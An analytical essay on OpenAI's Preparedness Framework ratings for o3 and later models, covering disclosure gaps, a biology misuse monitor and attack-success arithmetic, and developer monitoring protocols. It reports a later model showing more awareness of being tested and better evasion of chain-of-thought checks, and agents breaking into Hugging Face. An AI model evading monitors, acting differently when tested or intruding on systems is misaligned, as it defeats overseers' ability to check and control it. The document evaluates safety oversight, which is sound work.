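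This is a good reason not to let scores decide the verdict automatically, but it doesn't justify withholding the explanation. The more a verdict depends on judgement, the less readers can work out from the scores alone and the more they need the published reasons.

### OpenAI's own promise to explain

In its launch post, OpenAI said version 2 of the framework gives "clearer operational guidance" on how the company evaluates, governs and discloses. OpenAI promised in the framework to publish four kinds of information about major deployments.

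| Promised information | What the o3 and o4-mini card contains |
|---|---|
| Scope of testing | Descriptions of the tests and a list of outside assessors, with no word on whether the SAG saw other evidence |
| Capability evaluations for each Tracked Category | Results in all three categories, but none for chemistry |
| Reasoning for the deployment decision | Brief reasons in cybersecurity and self-improvement; in biology, no reason for thinking that novices get too little help |
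| Any other context that was decisive | Nothing that OpenAI identifies as decisive |

OpenAI mostly kept the first two promises but only partly kept the promise to give its reasoning. The framework requires no safeguards before launch for a model below High, so the reasoning for the verdict is also the main reasoning for releasing the model.

The framework allows OpenAI to shorten or redact what it publishes where necessary, for instance to protect safety or intellectual property. Either might be a fair reason to withhold biology questions. Publishing the pass mark for a test whose questions stay secret seems less likely to help anyone build a weapon, and OpenAI did not cite either reason for leaving the thresholds out. No outside body enforces its promise to publish. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that, given companies' record of late or missing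 safety reports, "voluntary commitments only go so far".

### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, researchers from several organisations, including METR and SecureBio, proposed a more detailed standard for reporting on chemistry and biology benchmarks, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and drew partly on reporting rules for clinical trials. The checklist covers each test's purpose, construction and grading, how the developer elicited the model's best performance, the results and their interpretation, and the human comparison. Because it assesses only the reporting, a poor test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

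STREAM also allows a developer to show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, instead of publishing them, and to include a statement from that body in its report. OpenAI could have done this with its indicative thresholds.

Three of STREAM's creators, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), then applied it to the o3 card in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* and compared the card with the reports on Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two of them graded each item separately, and the whole group then settled any differences. They invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalizing the grades.

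OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable STREAM criteria for ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for the long-form biology questions. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. OpenAI was therefore about level with Anthropic and well ahead of Google DeepMind. STREAM did not exist when OpenAI wrote the card, so a low count means that information is missing, not that OpenAI broke a rule. The count also weights every criterion equally, although the number of questions in a test matters much less to the verdict than the result that would have reversed it.

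Reed and colleagues give an example of how a missing detail can mislead. OpenAI's card reported the same score on the virology questions, 59%, for o3 and the older o1, which suggests no improvement. But in the harder format of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's single-answer version may have been too easy to distinguish the two models. OpenAI did state which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the card appeared, but OpenAI did not warn that the format might hide an improvement. Reed and colleagues praised OpenAI for explaining a similar change to ProtocolQA very clearly.

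Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met fully or in part by at least one of the three reports, and the other seven were met by none. No company published a sample question or a full account of its elicitation, or said which results would have changed its conclusion. Under STREAM, a developer should also report how long it had to interpret the results before launch and whether anyone notably disagreed about them. OpenAI reported neither for o3 and o4-mini, though it did include a forecast of the kind STREAM recommends, predicting that its models would soon reach High in biology.

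Reed and colleagues accepted that developers may have good reasons to prefer holistic judgement, but recommended that companies state in advance what pattern of results would signal a much higher risk. Companies could revise this as they learned more. Reed and colleagues noted that OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally and would only need to share them. For biology, OpenAI might have written that it would treat a model as High if its helpful-only version reached the expert consensus on both tests that had one. Outsiders could then have debated whether that threshold was right and checked whether o3 met it.

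## What did the below-High verdicts permit, and when did later models reach High?

Because the SAG found o3 and o4-mini below High, OpenAI could release them without a Safeguards Report, its internal case that a model's protections are adequate. It added several protections anyway, chiefly a monitor for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI then applied the o3 verdict to a programming agent, a web-browsing agent and a more powerful version of o3. It first treated a product as High in July 2025, in biology and chemistry. It did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026 and self-improvement in November 2026.

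### The biology monitor

The monitor is a reasoning system that checks the models' responses for biological and chemical danger and can block them. Red-teamers spent about 1,000 hours looking for dangerous biological answers and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. In OpenAI's simulated test, the monitor's blocking rules caught 305 of these, a recall of 98.7%.

OpenAI did not state which versions of the models the red-teamers attacked. If they attacked the launch versions, they got past the models' own refusals about once every three hours, and the monitor added a great deal of protection. OpenAI also did not report how many harmless conversations the monitor would block, which matters because a monitor that blocked everything would have a recall of 100%.

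With only four misses, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 0.4% to 3.3%, assuming the conversations were independent. Red-teamers often reuse a method that works, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

OpenAI acknowledged that its simulation left out adaptive attacks, in which a person tries a new strategy after the monitor blocks an answer. Even without learning anything from the blocks, a persistent attacker has a fair chance of getting one answer through. If the monitor misses a dangerous answer with probability m, the chance of at least one miss in k dangerous answers is

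1 − (1 − m)ᵏ.

With m = 4 ÷ 309 and k = 50, this is about 48%. An attacker who learned from each block could do better.

However, one answer is unlikely to be enough to make a weapon. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), OpenAI reasoned that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help with several steps. For someone to get ten dangerous answers past a monitor with this miss rate, the model would have to produce about 770 on average, which would give OpenAI many chances to notice and ban the account. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI relied on human monitoring to catch people who kept changing their approach.

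OpenAI listed other protections in the April card. It had filtered harmful material out of the training data and trained the models to refuse high-risk biological requests while still answering harmless ones. It tracked and disrupted high-priority hacking groups that used its products, and it was developing classifiers to find accounts that sent dangerous biological prompts.

### Were voluntary safeguards enough?

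If the models had been rated High, the SAG and OpenAI's leadership would have had to decide before launch whether these protections, including the monitor's 98.7% recall, were adequate. Because the models were rated below High, the framework didn't require that decision, and OpenAI could also have weakened or removed the monitor later without violating it.

The framework also requires strict controls against theft for models rated High. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported only "further investment in enhanced security", which outsiders cannot compare with any standard.

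The GPT-6 Astra card shows how much more OpenAI discloses when it has to write a Safeguards Report. OpenAI published a summary of the report, which explains how it expects attackers to behave and how each layer of protection should stop them. For biology and chemistry, OpenAI worked through three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker, and shared them with selected outside groups. It also tested the model against automated attackers that changed their strategy during a conversation, and counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt. These tests covered the model's refusals without the monitors, so they do not show how well the full system would resist an adaptive attacker. They still address a weakness that OpenAI had only acknowledged for o3.

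The requirement for safeguards after a High verdict comes from OpenAI's own policy, and OpenAI's leadership judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. When it published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, so some of the "required" safeguards are legally voluntary. A High verdict adds a named standard, a written argument and a person who has to approve it.

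OpenAI still had a good reason to add safeguards early, since running the monitor on models that did not need it could reveal faults before OpenAI depended on it.

### Products built on o3

OpenAI released Codex, an agent that writes and tests software, on 16 May 2025. It ran on codex-1, a version of o3 with further training in programming. A week later, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based model in Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, with a version of o3. For both products, it published an addendum to the o3 and o4-mini system card instead of a full new card.

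This approach fits the framework's rule that a below-High verdict ordinarily extends to derived models. The approach is easier to defend for Operator. OpenAI wrote that the new Operator had o3's programming skills but no native access to a coding environment or a command line, so it had fewer ways to hack or do AI research than o3 had in OpenAI's tests. Its most obvious new dangers, such as making an unwanted purchase or following malicious instructions on a web page, fall outside the Tracked Categories.

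Codex is a harder case because programming skill matters to both cybersecurity and self-improvement. But both verdicts depended heavily on o3's failures at longer, less clearly specified tasks, so a modest improvement in routine programming probably wouldn't have changed either verdict.

The dispute was over o3-pro, a version of o3 that reasons for longer. OpenAI released it on 10 June 2025 without a card or an addendum. The company said o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to the o3 card.

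Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that a "system card" exists because the model is not the only thing that matters. He thought OpenAI might have had a fair reason to skip a full assessment, for example that the results would have been much the same, but that it should have stated its reason. Mowshowitz assumed that o3-pro's results would differ from o3's and wanted to see them on OpenAI's charts.

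OpenAI's warning that longer runs could bring out more capability supports the critics, because o3-pro mainly offered extra reasoning. But anyone with access to o3 could already run it many times and keep the best answer, so o3-pro may have given a determined attacker little new.

Two months later, OpenAI handled a similar case differently. In the GPT-5 card, it reused most of the safety results from GPT-5's ordinary reasoning model for the "pro" version, which runs several lines of reasoning in parallel. But it tested the pro version separately in biology, because the extra computing power could raise some scores and the ordinary model was already near the High threshold. OpenAI said o3 was also near that threshold, so there was just as much reason to test o3-pro. OpenAI may have done so internally, but it published no results.

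### The first High verdicts

The table lists the first model OpenAI placed at each new level, with the time since the launch of o3.

| Date | Model | Rating | OpenAI's position | Time since o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precautionary | 3 months |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precautionary | 10 months |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Meets the threshold | Nearly 17 months |
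| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High in AI self-improvement | Meets the threshold | 19 months |

ChatGPT agent combined Operator's ability to use websites with deep research, and could also run commands on a computer. When launching it on 17 July 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

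OpenAI had no definitive evidence of this kind for o3 either, yet it had placed o3 below High. ChatGPT agent was more capable, and OpenAI had gathered more evidence about it, including scores from a panel of biology specialists. OpenAI had also changed how it handled uncertainty, treating an uncertain case as High in July after leaving a model "on the cusp" below the threshold in April.

OpenAI says it set out plans in June 2025 for stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and extra security controls as its models approached High in biology. A High verdict in April would have required adequate safeguards before launch, so it could have delayed o3. That gave OpenAI a commercial reason to prefer the lower rating, although there is no public evidence that this influenced the SAG.

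OpenAI took the same cautious approach to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule out that the model had reached High in cybersecurity, though it lacked definitive evidence. A month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). By July 2026, OpenAI had extended the practice to two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, which its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers alongside the flagship, Sol. OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but none reached High in self-improvement.

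### Would o3 pass the biology thresholds of 2026?

In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI published the indicative thresholds that the o3 card lacked. Two of them, 54% on ProtocolQA and 80% on the tacit knowledge test, had appeared in the o3 card as expert baselines. OpenAI did not state whether the SAG used these thresholds in April 2025, but they allow a rough comparison.

| Test | Threshold for High | o3 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
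|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 43.8% (SecureBio's result) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | Best version between 42% and 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | Between 63% and 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Not tested in April 2025 | 48.4% | 63.5% |

By these standards, o3 would have crossed one of the three thresholds, the one for virology. It scored well above that threshold, which OpenAI set at roughly the level of the 80th-percentile expert. The average human score that OpenAI had used for comparison in April 2025 did not show that o3 exceeded this level.

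GPT-6 Astra crossed three of four thresholds, though OpenAI suspected that two of the three tests the model passed were saturated. OpenAI concluded that it should "precautionarily" treat the model as High, and added that laboratory studies with novices might eventually change this conclusion.

Astra did no better on ProtocolQA than the best version of o3, although answers found online may have inflated o3's score. Neither model reached 54%, so o3's failure to do so is weak evidence that it was less dangerous than the models OpenAI now treats as High.

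The tacit knowledge result depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The test has 60 questions, so Astra's two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers. The difference is 16 questions that it refused or did not fully answer. Counting all 16 as correct gives an upper limit on what Astra knows. A middle course is to leave them out, which gives

38 ÷ 44 ≈ 86%,

still above the threshold. OpenAI described no such adjustment for o3. A helpful-only model would not need one, but any refusals by the o3 launch candidate would have lowered its score.

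OpenAI also explained that it calculated the 80% consensus on this test by grading the experts' most common answer to each question. That makes the threshold hard to reach, because individual mistakes cancel out.

These figures give the April verdict some support that OpenAI did not provide at the time, but they also make the verdict look close. On the three tests the models share, Astra crossed only one more threshold than o3, and only after the adjustment for refusals.

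### How far hacking ability has moved

In cybersecurity, o3 and the later models differ much more. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tested o3 and GPT-6 Astra on the same three kinds of skill.

| Average success rate | o3 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | 29% | 100% |
| Simulated network attacks | 29% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Irregular used different sets of challenges for o3 (36) and Astra (22), so the comparison is rough. A harder set of evasion challenges, for example, could hide progress in that skill.

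OpenAI has retired its Capture the Flag test because models now do too well on it. OpenAI's experts tested whether Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws alone by giving it a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools. They supervised but offered no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. It also gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours. o3, by contrast, had failed to break into a simulated online shop through a publicly known flaw.

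OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating, Critical, despite some contrary evidence. Irregular also tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, including some that required unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One part of the definition of Critical requires a model to exploit flaws in "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts described attacks on only two.

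OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity ten months after its verdict that o3 was below High. Its models had improved a great deal by then, so the later High and Critical ratings do not cast doubt on the o3 verdict.

### Self-improvement reaches High

GPT-6 Astra remained below High in self-improvement. OpenAI gave it 41 bugs from the company's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 bugs. That was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High, which the company did not publish, so readers cannot tell how close Astra came.

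Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached High. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers this model and a cheaper one, GPT-6.2 Sol, which remained below High in this category. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI also rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model rated High in this category that it was deploying externally, so a model it used only internally may have reached High earlier.

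OpenAI's wording was firmer than in the earlier first cases. It "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the threshold. It used the same language for both models in biology, where two months earlier it had called GPT-6 Astra's rating precautionary. Higher scores do not seem to explain that change, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that results on the tests for High had fallen slightly.

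The five self-improvement tests in the o3 card were all different from the five that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, so the results can't be compared directly. But the tasks show how much OpenAI's expectations have risen. o3 had to make code changes that a person had already described, while Astra had to work out why an experiment was going wrong. In another test, Astra had to choose the data and methods for training an existing model further, then run the training within five hours.

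For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI added closer monitoring and checks of the model's alignment to the security controls that the framework requires at this level. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting that the model had reached High, but doubted that these steps would be enough when they were most needed. He cited OpenAI's findings that the model showed more awareness of being tested than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading some checks of its chain of thought. Both findings make a low score from this model harder to trust than one from o3.

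### Does the April 2025 framework still apply?

Version 2 appears to have still been in force in November 2026, since the GPT-6.2 ratings use its two levels and three Tracked Categories. When OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating in September, it also linked to the April 2025 announcement as its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI has promised to revise the framework, which it described as a "living document" in April 2025. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that recent progress called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current version. It gave no date for a new version.

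In the meantime, OpenAI has added rules beyond the framework's existing text. Since the summer of 2026, it has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated Sol only High, a level at which the framework does not generally require safeguards during development.

Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who must pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it observes.

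Astra was also the first test of the framework's rule that OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, when OpenAI could not yet rule out a Critical rating, it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. This was less than a complete halt, but OpenAI acted before it had reached a verdict. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

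OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, the day after the GPT-6.2 card, sets out the company's current safeguards by stage. They include isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. The Preparedness Framework had required none of these for o3 and o4-mini.
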